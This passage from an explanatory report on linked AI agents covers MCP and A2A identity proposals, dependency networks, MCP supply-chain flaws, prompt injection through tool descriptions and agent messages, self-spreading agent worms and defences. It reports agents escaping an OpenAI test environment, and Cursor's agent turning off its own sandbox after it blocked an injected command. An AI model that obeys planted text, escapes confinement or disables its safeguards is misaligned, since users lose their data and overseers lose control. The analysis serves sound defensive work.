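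For the visa agent, a travel industry body might run test applications and sign the result. The signature would show the assistant that an organization with a reputation to lose had examined the agent. But the body would have to design and repeat the tests, and small operators may not be able to afford the fee. A result can also become outdated, because the operator can replace the agent's model the day after the test and clients can't see the change through A2A. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their attestations don't cover how an agent behaves when it runs.

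Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *InterSAGE*, which proposes a layer of identity and trust alongside MCP and A2A. They write that an agent "cannot advertise skills it does not hold", because every skill on its list would be a signed credential tied to that agent. This would stop an agent from copying another's credential. But the skill's distributor issues the credential, so its value depends on whether the distributor did any testing.

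### InterSAGE and the drafts at the IETF

InterSAGE's identity card would separately certify an agent's developer, code, operator and place of deployment. An attacker who took over the travel company's servers couldn't then pass off different code as the original developer's. Zou and colleagues argue that OAuth can't provide this because its designers intended it for a person authorizing an application, and its tokens identify only the application.

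InterSAGE also uses signed credentials to cap an agent's permissions. The developer sets the first limit, and the limit narrows from there until the agent runs. If a company relies on policy software alone, one bad setting can accidentally widen an agent's access. In InterSAGE, a later setting could not exceed the signed limit. This is an advantage if the limit is tight, but a developer who wants to sell an agent to many customers has a reason to make it loose.

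Companies would need issuers and keys for all four parts of the identity, and presumably new certificates whenever the code changed. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs and performance measurements to later publications. An earlier design by the same group relied on a blockchain, which they found slow and costly to use. InterSAGE drops the blockchain, but they haven't yet shown that the replacement is fast.

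At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, several groups are instead extending tokens that companies already use:

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common way to identify the agents in a chain across different kinds of token. A companion draft from McGuinness adds receipts for earlier hops.
- Sharma (2026), in *Identity Propagation Context for Multi-Hop Delegation in OAuth 2.0 Environments*, has each organisation verify the previous signature and sign again before passing the identity on. The design includes a limit on the number of hops and a way to cancel everything downstream at once.
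- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six versions of a recorded chain, which differ partly in how much of it each recipient can see.

The choice of versions matters because a full record reduces A2A's opacity. The hotel would learn which assistant the employee uses, and her employer would learn which suppliers the travel company buys from. If the travel company reveals only the current agent, it keeps its suppliers private, but the hotel has less information to check.

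All of these proposals are drafts rather than standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless it is renewed. The delegation record by Liu and colleagues is due to expire on 8 December 2026. The proposals also overlap. If the hotel adopts one format and the travel company another, they will need custom code to translate between them, which shared protocols were meant to make unnecessary. The IETF work still looks more likely than InterSAGE to reach ordinary companies, because it builds on the login systems they already have.

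### A valid token and the wrong hotel

Suppose the companies adopt every repair. The hotel's agent can verify the employee's identity, the chain of agents, the spending limit and a certificate for the travel company's booking skill. The travel company's agent then books a noisy hotel an hour from the client's office because the hotel pays a commission. The price is within the limit, so every check passes.

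No repair can detect this, because each one compares a request with something a person or company has already signed. The employee signed a budget and dates, and her reasons for the trip appear at most as a sentence of ordinary text. AGNTCY acknowledges that such a sentence can help a person decide whether to approve an action, but that no server can check a call against it. The agent may also have no bad intent and may have simply misunderstood her or obeyed text that an outsider planted in its context.

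AGNTCY supports its case for task-bound permissions with an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents with a legitimate goal escaped their test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. The example shows that agents can misbehave even when their instructions are legitimate. It is weaker evidence that better tokens would help, because the agents escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, and a narrow token doesn't restrain a program that can get around the software that checks the token.

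Signed records are more useful after something goes wrong. If the employee complains about the noisy hotel, her employer can use them to show that the travel company's agent chose it and ask for a refund. With unsigned logs, each company could blame the next. The employer still has to notice the problem and have a contract that makes the travel company responsible for the agents it brings in.

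## How separate links become a dependency network

In the Lisbon trip example, the employer connected the assistant to the calendar server and the travel company, the travel company chose its fare database and hotels, and the hotel chose its own software. Nobody designed the whole system, but together these links form a dependency network, a graph of agents, tools and services in which an arrow from A to B means that A relies on B.

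### The Lisbon trip as a graph

Each agent, tool or service is a node, and each arrow is a directed link. Suppose that the assistant, the travel company's agent and the hotel's agent all run on models from the same provider. The graph then looks like this:

```text
employee's assistant
  --> calendar server
  --> model provider
  --> travel company's agent
        ..> fare database
        ..> model provider
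        ..> hotel's agent
              ..> reservation system
              ..> model provider
```

The employee or her employer can find out about the dependencies shown with solid arrows, but not those shown with dotted ones. The model provider appears three times but counts as one node, so the graph has seven nodes and eight links.

A node's out-degree is the number of systems it relies on directly, and its in-degree is the number that rely directly on it. The assistant has an out-degree of 3. The model provider has an in-degree of 3, and no other node has an in-degree above 1. A node with an unusually high in-degree is a hub.

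The assistant also depends indirectly on the fare database, the hotel's agent and the reservation system, because the travel company's agent can't finish the booking without them. The employee can't see five of the eight arrows, including two of the three that lead to the hub. If the model provider has an outage, she may skip her assistant and use the travel company's agent through its website, without knowing that this agent relies on the same provider.

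Hidden dependencies can multiply with each hop. If every system relies on three others, with no overlap, a system has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 dependencies within three hops, and its owner chose only three of them.

Much of this graph would exist without linked agents. The travel company already needed its fare database, and the hotel needed its reservation system. The companies also relied on each other, but through staff who could call when a system was down. Linking replaces those staff with software, which can only use a fallback that somebody has built.

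### Possible, configured and used links

In a network of n nodes, each node can point to n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) possible directed links. This is twice the number of pairs, because A can rely on B without B relying on A. For a hundred agents it comes to 9,900. Density is the share of possible links that exist:

d = m / n(n − 1)

where m is the number of actual links. For the Lisbon trip, d = 8 / 42, or about 19%.

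The result depends on whether a link counts when it is possible, configured or used. A shared protocol makes a link possible between any application and any tool that support it. The link is configured once someone enters the server's address or launch command in the application's settings, and it is used only when a call goes through. The employee's assistant might have a dozen servers configured but call only the calendar.

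Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest dataset on configured links in *MCP-Eco*. By June 2026 they had collected 78,302 projects that appeared to be MCP servers and 16,165 code repositories that appeared to use them. They found 9,200 entries naming a server in the repositories' configuration files and matched 5,975 of these to a server in the dataset, which gave 5,138 distinct pairs of a repository and a server.

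Only about four in every million of the roughly 1.27 billion possible pairs (16,165 × 78,302) were configured. This is an undercount, because the crawler checked only twelve fixed file locations and couldn't match 35% of the entries it found. Tounoussi and colleagues also haven't measured how accurate the matches are. But even if the true number were a hundred times higher, only about 0.04% of possible pairs would be configured. The dataset covers only configuration, so it doesn't show how many of these links carry any calls.

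Large networks almost always have a low density. If each node relies on k others on average, the density of a network of n nodes is k / (n − 1). With k = 5, the density is 50% for 11 nodes but 0.05% for 10,001, although the average node has just as many dependencies. Density also doesn't show whether a network has hubs. If 999 systems all rely on one service and on nothing else, the density is only 0.1%. The degree of each node, meaning its number of links, is therefore a better guide to dependence than density.

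#### Has anyone mapped the agents?

There appears to be no public map of live traffic between agents. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found 310 public Agent Cards. There are 310 × 309 = 95,790 possible directed links between these agents, but the cards don't show whether any of them exist. Companies could have many more private links that they don't publish. The idea of a dense network of agents is therefore an inference from what the protocols allow and from adoption announcements.

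*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examined 341 MCP clients listed in online marketplaces in mid-2025 and found that 80.9% connected to only one server. Claude's directory now lists more than 950 servers, so the number a typical assistant connects to (its out-degree) has probably risen since then.

Separate links join into chains only if some programs both offer tools and call other programs' tools. The share of programs that do both is unknown. An earlier dataset by Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini put 1,240 of 2,297 MCP repositories in this group, which would suggest that chains are common, but Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, found mistakes among those labels. One of the 1,240 was Google's Gemini CLI, which they classify as only an application, and another was a page of documentation.

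### An MCP server as a dependency

Programmers have long relied on other people's code, usually in the form of libraries. A developer installs a library through a package manager, which records its name and version in a file called a manifest. Majeed and colleagues argue that an MCP server is also a dependency, but one without most of these arrangements:

| | Library | MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| When its behaviour can change | When someone installs a new version | At any time, if the server is remote |
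| Who decides when to call it | A programmer, in the code | The model, while it runs |
| Where an application records it | In a manifest with a standard name | In a file, a database or the code, under any name |
| Where to look up known flaws | In public vulnerability databases | In no dedicated database |

Suppose the calendar company changes `find_free_days` so that it treats tentative appointments as free. The assistant gets the new behaviour on its next call. Nobody at the employer installs anything, so nothing prompts them to test the change. Ordinary web services can change in this way too. But if a web service renames an input, a conventional program usually breaks and a developer investigates, whereas a model can read the new description and adapt. The assistant then keeps working, so the employer may not notice the change.

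A local server is more like a library because it is distributed as a package. But if its launch command doesn't specify a version, the computer may fetch a newer version than the one the user first tried.

Because the model chooses which calls to make, a reviewer can't find every use of a server by searching an application's code, as she could with a library.

Padilla filed the flaws from the scan of public servers as GitHub security advisories, so the lack of a vulnerability database is less complete than Majeed and colleagues suggest. An advisory helps people who installed the affected package, but it is less useful to those who call a remote server and can't see which package or version the operator runs.

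### What 1,723 applications do

To find out how developers handle these dependencies, Majeed and colleagues searched GitHub for applications that connect to MCP servers. They ran 46 queries, dropped projects with fewer than ten stars, and used a language model to sort the remaining 6,990 repositories. This left 1,723 applications. They worked out a classification by reading 50 of them by hand, and a second model applied it to the rest. The results, from July 2026, are:

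| Practice | Share of applications | Applications classified |
|---|---|---|
| Store the list of servers in a file | 85.2% | 1,687 |
| Use an official MCP SDK | 81.1% | 1,710 |
| Log at least some MCP activity | 90.8% | 1,714 |
| Let users enable or disable servers or tools | 77.2% | 1,717 |
| Require approval before a tool runs | 37.2% | 1,714 |

Most applications use a configuration file, but its name varies. The most common name, `mcp.json`, appears in only 30.7% of the applications that use files. An employer therefore can't find every MCP server its staff depend on by searching for one file name, whereas it could find JavaScript libraries by searching for `package.json`. A few applications have no configuration file to find because they write the server's address into their code or take it from the command line.

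In 62.8% of the applications, an enabled tool can run as soon as the model calls it, without user approval. NextChat, for example, sends the model's request straight to the tool and logs it, while ChatMCP first opens a dialog that the user has to answer.

The 62.8% is a share of applications, not of tool calls. Each application counts once, however many people use it, and the study excludes closed-source products. About 31% of the applications are developer tools or infrastructure, where a prompt before every call may make little sense. On the other hand, an application counts as requiring approval even if its users can switch the prompts off. One of these, 5ire, lets the user choose "always" for a tool, which then runs without a prompt.

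More worryingly, 20.0% of the applications have neither an approval step nor a way to disable particular servers or tools, so the model can call any connected tool without approval. Tools that change something outside the model also rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, which Majeed and colleagues cite.

Labelling errors are unlikely to change the findings much. When the researchers checked another 30 applications by hand, the model's labels were right 96.5% of the time.

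### Shared parts below the servers

Servers have dependencies of their own, so two competing calendar companies may rely on the same library. Tounoussi and colleagues recorded 662,693 declared dependencies, or about 8.5 per server project. They don't rank the libraries, but anyone could use the dataset to count how many servers share each one.

Guo and colleagues analysed 8,060 servers and found that 55.0% were written mainly in JavaScript and 38.3% in Python. They call this a supply-chain monoculture, because a flaw in a popular package could affect thousands of servers. The language figures alone don't show this, since two Python servers need not share any package. Their clearest example is Spring, a framework that nearly all the Java servers use, but there were only 126 Java servers, 1.6% of the total. A flaw in a widely used JavaScript or Python package, such as zod or pydantic, which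 check that incoming data has the right form, could affect far more servers.

The official SDKs are another shared dependency, used by 81.1% of applications. Each programming language has its own SDK, so a coding mistake in the Python SDK wouldn't normally affect a Java application, but a poor design decision could be repeated in every language.

### Servers that disappear

A dependency can also disappear. On 21 July 2026 Padilla confirmed 464 public MCP servers, and three days later 193 of them (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers. Possible reasons include temporary test deployments, restarts on free hosting platforms, and developers closing their laptops.

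The true turnover is probably lower. The second scan found only 25 servers that the first had not, so the total fell from 464 to 296. If servers come and go at this rate, nearly as many should have appeared as disappeared. The public MCP network is unlikely to have shrunk by 36% in three days, so the second scan probably missed servers that were still running. Each scan was also a single snapshot, so a server that was restarting at the time would count as gone.

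The most dangerous servers were more stable. Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical in the first scan, 9 (22%) were missing from the second. Padilla suggests that these servers may support real work, while many of the others were experiments. If so, the turnover would be weak evidence about the servers companies rely on most.

When a short-lived server shuts down, anyone who depends on it loses the tool. The server's address may also stay in the application's settings, and on some hosting platforms another person might later be able to claim that address and receive the application's calls.

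Figures on maintenance are even less reliable. Guo and colleagues report that 21.9% of servers had been inactive for more than a year, but they collected their data between July and September 2025, less than a year after Anthropic released MCP. Either those repositories contain something other than working MCP servers, or the figure is wrong.

### The OX Security dispute

In April 2026 a security company claimed that one design decision had exposed a large part of the MCP ecosystem. The decision concerns how hosts start local servers. A host runs a command from its configuration, and the SDK's function for this runs whatever command it receives. That causes no trouble when the employee sets up a calendar server on her own laptop. But if a company's web application lets visitors add their own MCP servers through a form, a visitor could, for example, enter a command that copies the company's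 passwords, and the application would run it on the company's machine.

According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, the researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, which let developers configure a custom local server. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes it as an architectural flaw that developers inherit when they build on Anthropic's official SDK in any supported language. OX Security estimated the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Its researchers also ran commands on six live commercial platforms.

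OX Security says it repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix the root cause, but that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol's architecture. Anthropic held that the way the SDKs start local servers is a secure default, and that developers are responsible for checking any input before it reaches the function that starts the servers.

Anthropic and OX Security seem to agree on what the SDKs do but disagree about who should prevent their misuse. Anthropic has a point, because the function is meant to start programs, and the SDK has no way to distinguish a command from the computer's owner from one sent by a stranger. The best evidence against Anthropic's position is OX Security's list of ten affected products, including LiteLLM and the coding tool Windsurf. When independent developers keep misusing a function in the same way, its design is probably part of the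 problem.

The six platforms and ten products show that the problem is real, but the estimate that it affects 200,000 instances is much less convincing. An application is vulnerable only if an outsider can influence the command it runs. Downloads don't measure this, since they include copies used to build servers that never start another program. OX Security doesn't say how many of the 200,000 instances let outsiders influence that command. It also sells software that detects this mistake, and promotes it in the same announcement.

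#### One repair for everyone

A flaw in a shared SDK is also easier to repair than the same flaw repeated across custom connectors, because one team can write the fix and the others only have to update.

Repairing the products one at a time has been slow, which supports the case for changing the SDKs. SecurityWeek reported that the research led to patches for more than 10 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. However, OX Security's published list marks only three of its ten entries as patched, with six marked as reported and one as having a warning.

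OX Security suggests that the SDKs could accept only commands declared in a manifest, or only those on an approved list, and says this change would instantly protect every project that uses them. But a product keeps the SDK version it was built with until its developer releases an update and the customer installs it. The change also wouldn't protect applications that don't use an official SDK, which make up 18.9% of those studied by Majeed and colleagues.

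A list of approved programs may not be enough either. Upsonic, one of the ten products, already had one, but attackers could get around it by passing extra arguments to `npx` and `npm`, two permitted programs that can download and run code. A manifest would be stricter, but someone would have to decide which manifests to trust, and developers who write their own local servers would have more work.

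Neither change will happen while the SDKs' maintainers believe there is nothing to repair.

### Registries and pinned versions

Package managers give developers a place to look up a library, a stable name for it and a record of its versions. MCP registries, which are catalogues of servers, could serve some of the same purposes. A registry can check who publishes a server, warn about known flaws and remove a malicious entry.

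Many registries do little checking. OX Security submitted a malicious test entry to 11 of them, and 9 accepted it. Guo and colleagues found that 52.4% of the 16,950 servers listed across six marketplaces were empty, abandoned or otherwise of little value. At least 32% of the projects they studied appeared in more than one marketplace, so users may still find a malicious server in one marketplace after another has removed it.

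OX Security advises companies to install servers only from verified sources, such as GitHub's MCP registry. This is sensible, but it gives the registry's operator more influence. If most users rely on one registry, it becomes a hub too, and an attacker who gets a malicious server past its checks can reach all of them.

An entry that was safe when the registry accepted it may not stay safe. For a local server, a user can guard against this by pinning the version, which means putting an exact version number in the launch command:

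```text
npx calendar-server@1.4.2
```

A user who has pinned an earlier version won't receive a malicious version 1.4.3 published by someone who stole the developer's account, but they also won't receive a version 1.4.3 that fixes a security flaw. Pinning therefore works best when someone reviews new versions promptly. For ordinary libraries, software can read the manifest and suggest updates. This is harder for MCP servers because the software must first find where each application keeps its list of servers.

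Pinning the server also doesn't necessarily pin its libraries, so a fresh installation may fetch newer versions of them. Nobody seems to know how common pinning is. Tounoussi and colleagues leave the question to other researchers, although the launch commands in their dataset could help answer it.

Users can't pin a remote server, because its operator decides which code to run. A host could instead store a hash of the tool definitions that the user approved, and ask for approval again if they change. This would catch a new description or a new input, but not new code behind the same description. For example, `find_free_days` could start sending a copy of every request to an advertiser without any change to its definition.

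The assistant can pin even less of the travel company's agent. It could store a hash of the Agent Card, but the card doesn't determine which model, fare database or hotel's agent will handle the next booking.

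## How harmful instructions travel between linked systems

Even if a company pins every server and checks every login, its agents can still receive harmful instructions as ordinary text over a link that works correctly. Suppose a stranger sends an employee a meeting invitation that contains an instruction to her AI assistant. The calendar server is genuine, the token is valid, and the tool returns exactly what the calendar contains. The login identifies only the company that delivered the text, not the stranger who wrote it.

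Conventional software has a defence that language models lack. A programmer who sends a name to a database can mark it as data, and the database then won't run it as a command, whatever it contains. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts, but no label guarantees that the model will treat a tool result only as information. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows an instruction that an outsider has put there.

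### Three ways into the context

The most familiar way for harmful instructions to enter a system is through retrieved content, such as web pages, emails, invitations and hotel listings. An attacker only has to put text where an agent will look, and needs no access to anyone's system. A host can't strip out every instruction, because useful content often contains legitimate ones, such as a request in an invitation that guests bring a passport.

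#### Tool descriptions

According to AI Central's *The Model Context Problem*, researchers at Invariant Labs found that an attacker could hide instructions in the description of a harmless-looking tool. For example, a tool that looks to the user like a calculator could have a description that instructs the model to hand over a private file.

A poisoned description can also change how the model uses another server's tools. An article on the Norwegian site Unfold describes an agent connected to a legitimate WhatsApp server and a malicious second server. The second server's description led the agent to send the user's messages, along with recent chat history, to an attacker's number. The attack required no flaw in the WhatsApp server because the model read both servers' descriptions in the same context.

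The best-known measurement is MCPTox, an August 2025 benchmark. According to AI Central, MCPTox tested 20 agents with 1,312 malicious test cases built around 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against several models, and 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, the most vulnerable. More capable models tended to do worse, apparently because they followed instructions better. All of these models are now more than a year old, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The test cases also start with a poisoned tool already connected, so they don't measure how often users connect one.

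An operator can also poison a tool's description after the user has approved it. A host could detect the change by comparing the new description's hash with a stored hash of the approved one. Anbiaee and colleagues measured a related failure, in which a host connected to several servers runs a tool from the wrong one. They attribute it to the lack of a mandatory check that ties each tool to its provider.

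#### Messages from other agents

Messages from other agents are the hardest to filter because they are meant to get the receiver to do something. A filter that flagged every request for action would flag all of A2A's normal traffic.

The position of planted text in the prompt may also affect whether a model follows it. In tests on three agent frameworks, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) found that models complied much more often with planted text in the user's part of the prompt than in the system part, where developers put standing rules. The tests used stored files, not A2A messages. But an A2A message from a client agent arrives labelled `ROLE_USER`, and a developer who passes it to the model as the user's words would be putting it in the riskier position.

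### How a link joins a reader to an actor

On the Lisbon trip, the travel company's agent reads hotel listings, and anyone who runs a guesthouse can write one. Suppose a listing contains an instruction for agents to collect the traveller's other appointments. The travel company's agent can't read the employee's calendar, so it can't follow the instruction by itself. But it can pause its task and ask the assistant for more input. The assistant can read the calendar, and the request comes over an authenticated link from a company that the employer approved. If the assistant answers, the travel company's agent receives the appointments and may pass them to the guesthouse with the booking.

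The attacker, who had no way to contact the assistant himself, used one system to read the hostile text and another to get the data. As a hypothetical example, if the travel company's agent passes on one planted instruction in five and the assistant obeys one in three of those, one in fifteen succeeds. Without the link, hardly any would succeed, because staff at the travel company would have to copy an odd request into an email and the employee would have to type out her appointments in reply.

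Developers have good reasons to apply lighter checks to known partners, since a booking would be slow if the assistant treated each question from the travel company as an attack. But applying lighter checks to everything the partner sends is a mistake, because the travel company's agent also reads text from people the employer never approved.

The agents in a chain also have different powers. In Zha and Wang's threat model, some agents can only handle files and messages, while others can run code. Zha and Wang report that planted text could move from a weaker agent to a stronger one because the stronger agent treated the weaker one's message as legitimate work. Narrow permissions on the weaker agent don't help much if it can ask the stronger one to act for it.

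### The October 2026 reports

In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin published an update on attacks he calls protocol pivoting. His preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) defines the term as entering through one protocol and exploiting the trust between protocols to gain capabilities that only another offers. His IETF draft *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) outlines one such attack. Text planted by an attacker leads an agent using MCP to call an internal tool. The agent then delegates work over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's standing and negotiates with an outside service in its name.

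The flaws behind the October update are narrower. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations had fixed server-side request forgery in their MCP servers. A server with this flaw fetches an address without checking where it leads, so whoever steers the agent can make the server contact systems inside its operator's network.

Google's case is the best documented. Versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects without checking the final address. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against domain names that point to a different address after being checked. JPMorgan Chase had two tools for fetching documentation, but only one checked addresses against an approved list, and the other fetched from any address. Mohiuddin rates that flaw as medium severity and says the bank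 has deployed a fix. The database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang made the other three fixes. Mohiuddin says five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

Google gave its own flaw a high severity score of 8.0 out of 10, while sec-certs' *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) lists it as medium. *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, repeats Google's score without an independent assessment by the agency. Google's scoring includes no harm to systems beyond the vulnerable one, so it doesn't measure how far an attack could travel. According to the official description, a "malicious data-driven prompt" could trigger the flaw, which means that text the model reads could be enough.

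A Russian-language report on the technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, goes further and says Mohiuddin demonstrated attacks in which one agent passes a planted instruction to the next as normal work. Its list of affected organisations includes the security company Rapid7, which fixed a flaw rated 2.7 in September. But the fixes only confirm that certain servers would fetch addresses they shouldn't, which is the last step of such an attack, and don't show a planted instruction crossing from one company's agent to another's. In his June draft, Mohiuddin wrote that he had tested his scanner on purpose-built targets and had not yet validated it on production systems.

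Mohiuddin predicted in May that if the problem was structural, teams with no code in common would all make the same mistake. He regards the five fixes as confirmation. They are some evidence, but five fixes mean little without the number of servers he tested, and web developers made this mistake long before MCP. His draft also overstates its case by claiming that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements, when its login rules contain many.

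According to the iXBT report, Markus Vervier of X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about the mechanism, since the model makes the same error whichever protocol delivers the text. The new name is still useful if it leads a company to examine what its agents accept from one another. A team that tests the assistant and the travel company's agent separately could find both acceptable and miss problems in how they work together.

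### Instructions that copy themselves

An injected instruction can include an order to pass it on to other systems. Researchers had already shown this with Morris II, a worm that spread among simplified email assistants. In 2026, two groups tested self-spreading instructions on agent software that people actually use.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, a personal-agent program with more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. OpenClaw agents can run commands, keep files between sessions and post in shared chat channels. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if it stored the attacker's instructions so that they survived a restart, acted on them, and passed them on to other agents without further help.

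In 2,250 trials across five language models, covering three routes of infection and three harmful aims, 63% of attacks succeeded. Attacks through add-ons from a public marketplace succeeded 82% of the time and worked against every model. If each route had the same number of trials, the other two averaged about 54%. The choice of model still matters, because some models blocked certain harmful actions even after reading the instructions.

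The instructions spread over as many as five hops. They mostly died out because models lost parts of the text when rewriting it to pass along. Adapted versions had similar success on Hermes Agent, which has separate code, so the weakness isn't a bug in one program.

Zha and Wang looked for ways around that limit. They used language models to search for wording that keeps its effect after another model summarises or paraphrases it. They report that instructions crossed three hops between different frameworks without anyone clicking or approving anything. They have withheld the frameworks' names and the detailed rates while the maintainers work on fixes, so outsiders can't check the results yet. Still, the work is a reason not to count on rewording as a defence.

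Both groups ran their attacks in controlled testbeds, and neither reports an outbreak among real users. Unlike the agents on the Lisbon trip, the agents they studied sat in chat channels where any participant could address them, and OpenClaw's default settings let the model run tools without a second check. A hotel's agent that accepts A2A requests only from twenty known companies, and keeps no memory of a booking once it is finished, would give such instructions far fewer ways to spread. How far an instruction spreads across a network also depends on which agents are connected to each other, which the next section covers.

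### Defences

Model makers can train models to ignore planted instructions, but developers can't assume that this always works. Most other defences try to limit the damage when a model follows the instructions anyway.

#### Asking a person first

An obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each consequential action, but most of the open-source MCP applications that Majeed and colleagues studied don't require approval. In its dispute with OX Security, Anthropic argued that the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the file change first, according to ITPro.

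Approval prompts also protect users less than they appear to. Some coding tools ask developers whether they trust a project. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Gal Weizman of Forever Security says that refusing makes the tool unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". In the WhatsApp attack, the user had to scroll through the dialog to see the altered recipient.

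An approval can also cover more than the user meant. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports on a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Researchers at Glow Labs found that injected text could make it run any command on the developer's machine. The host allowed this because the developer had approved web browsing. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and won't repair it. Nobody has yet seen an attacker use the flaw.

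Approval works better when requests for it are rare and specific. A question like "Pay 240 euros to this hotel?" gives the employee something to check. But her assistant can only ask about its own actions. When the hotel's agent acts on a planted instruction, the request she approved may be two handoffs earlier.

#### Separating reading from acting

A developer can also keep the model that reads untrusted text away from the tools that can do damage. The travel company could have one model read the listings and return only a price, a date and a room type from a fixed list. A second model, which can make payments, would receive only those fields. A planted sentence can't fit into any of them, although the first model could still be tricked into returning a wrong price. The drawback is that details without a field, such as the roadworks outside the hotel, never reach the second model.

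Zha and Wang propose a version for a single agent, which loses its riskier powers after it reads outside text. For example, the travel company's agent could still compare rooms, but it couldn't pay for one unless it was restarted or a person approved the payment.

Isolation is the defense with the best experimental result so far. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which confines what an agent's tools can reach, stopped their attack completely. But none of the public configurations they examined had the controls that would break the cycle of infection switched on. Users probably install a personal agent because it can reach their files and accounts, and confinement limits that access.

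An agent must not be able to turn off its own sandbox. During Forever Security's tests, the sandbox in the coding tool Cursor blocked an injected command. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, though the planted text contained no instruction to do so.

#### Tracking where text came from

Software can label text from outside and keep the label attached as agents copy and summarise it. Zha and Wang use this to block a particular sequence:

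W(f, t₁) ≺ R(f, t₂) ≺ A(t₃)

Outside text can cause harm when an agent writes it into a stored file, a model later reads the file into its context, and the model then takes a high-risk action. Any of these steps may be harmless alone. For example, an agent can save a hotel review and read it back later, as long as it can't then take high-risk actions.

They prove that persistent instructions can't spread if the software enforces this rule at every step, and report that their defence stopped all the attacks they had demonstrated while ordinary work continued. The proof depends on complete labelling, so the rule no longer applies if a program summarises the review and drops the label. The same two researchers designed the attacks, the defence and the tests of ordinary work.

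Links between companies make labelling harder. The travel company would have to label which parts of its message came from a hotel listing, and the assistant would have to rely on those labels. Almost everything useful for the Lisbon trip also comes from outside, so a strict rule would soon restrict nearly every step. The employer would then have to decide which labelled text may lead to which actions, and someone would have to maintain those rules.

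#### Filtering calls at a gateway

A gateway can block calls to forbidden tools, but injected text often leads to a permitted call with harmful contents. Kale warns that the July 2026 revision of MCP leaves openings for attack that network-level security tools can't detect.

A gateway can also scan the text itself, but this causes false alarms. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day, 10 of which contain planted instructions. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary calls would stop 9 attacks and interrupt about 1,000 legitimate calls. Staff who review that many alerts to find nine attacks will probably start approving flagged calls without checking them.

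Rules about addresses can be enforced without recognising hostile text. Syed's draft recommends that servers check the real destination when they connect, refuse redirects by default and run under outgoing traffic limits set outside the application. Such limits would have blocked requests to internal systems through the flaws reported in October, whatever the model had read. They wouldn't stop the assistant from sending the employee's appointments to the travel company, because that address is on the approved list.

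### What a lone agent already faces

An agent can fall for planted text even when it isn't linked to other agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, with targets that ranged from Claude for Chrome to an agent's stored memory. In Forever Security's attack on Cursor, a web page showed the developer a harmless-looking button that hid a command for the agent. The developer only had to press Enter for the agent to run it. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

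These attacks still depend on a tool that brings in outside text and lets the model act. If nothing were linked in the Lisbon trip example, the employee could paste a listing containing harmful instructions into her assistant, and the model could give her bad advice, but it couldn't open her calendar or pay anyone. Most of the danger therefore comes from the first link that lets the model both read outside text and act, before any agent communicates with another.

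How much risk the later links add depends on what the first agent could already do. A coding agent with full access to a laptop can leak its owner's passwords by itself, so connecting it to a second agent may not make the worst case much worse. The travel company's agent reads text from hundreds of strangers but has no access to the employee's calendar. Linking it to an assistant that does have access gives those strangers a way to reach the calendar.

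The shared protocols create only part of this risk. Custom connectors would also pass along a poisoned hotel listing. But if the employer's own developers had built the calendar connector, they would have written the tool's description themselves, and the calendar company couldn't have changed it overnight. MCP lets each server's operator write that description, so the risk of poisoned descriptions comes largely from the standard.

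## How connectivity changes the size of a failure

A planted instruction, a crashed server or a bad model update might spoil one booking or ten thousand, depending largely on how the systems around the fault rely on one another. A job that needs many services fails when any one of them is down. A fault can also spread from system to system over their links, a process called contagion. In a common shock, a fault in something that many systems share affects them at the same time, even if they aren't linked to each other. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a spare provider helps during an outage but also gives a planted instruction another way in.

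### Jobs that need every service

Suppose a job needs ten services, each of which works 99% of the time, and none of them has a substitute. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten are working is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

If a job depends on ten services and each independently fails one time in a hundred, the job fails almost one time in ten. The assistant booking the Lisbon trip relies directly or indirectly on six other systems, so at the same failure rate the booking would fail about 6% of the time.

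The answer changes if the services fail together. If all ten run in one data centre and stop only when it does, the job works 99% of the time. Sharing a data centre makes this job more reliable, but a fault there also stops every other job that depends on it.

Some of these failures would happen without linking, because booking by email depends on many of the same services. Linking adds the failures that staff would have worked around and the failures of any service the job didn't need before.

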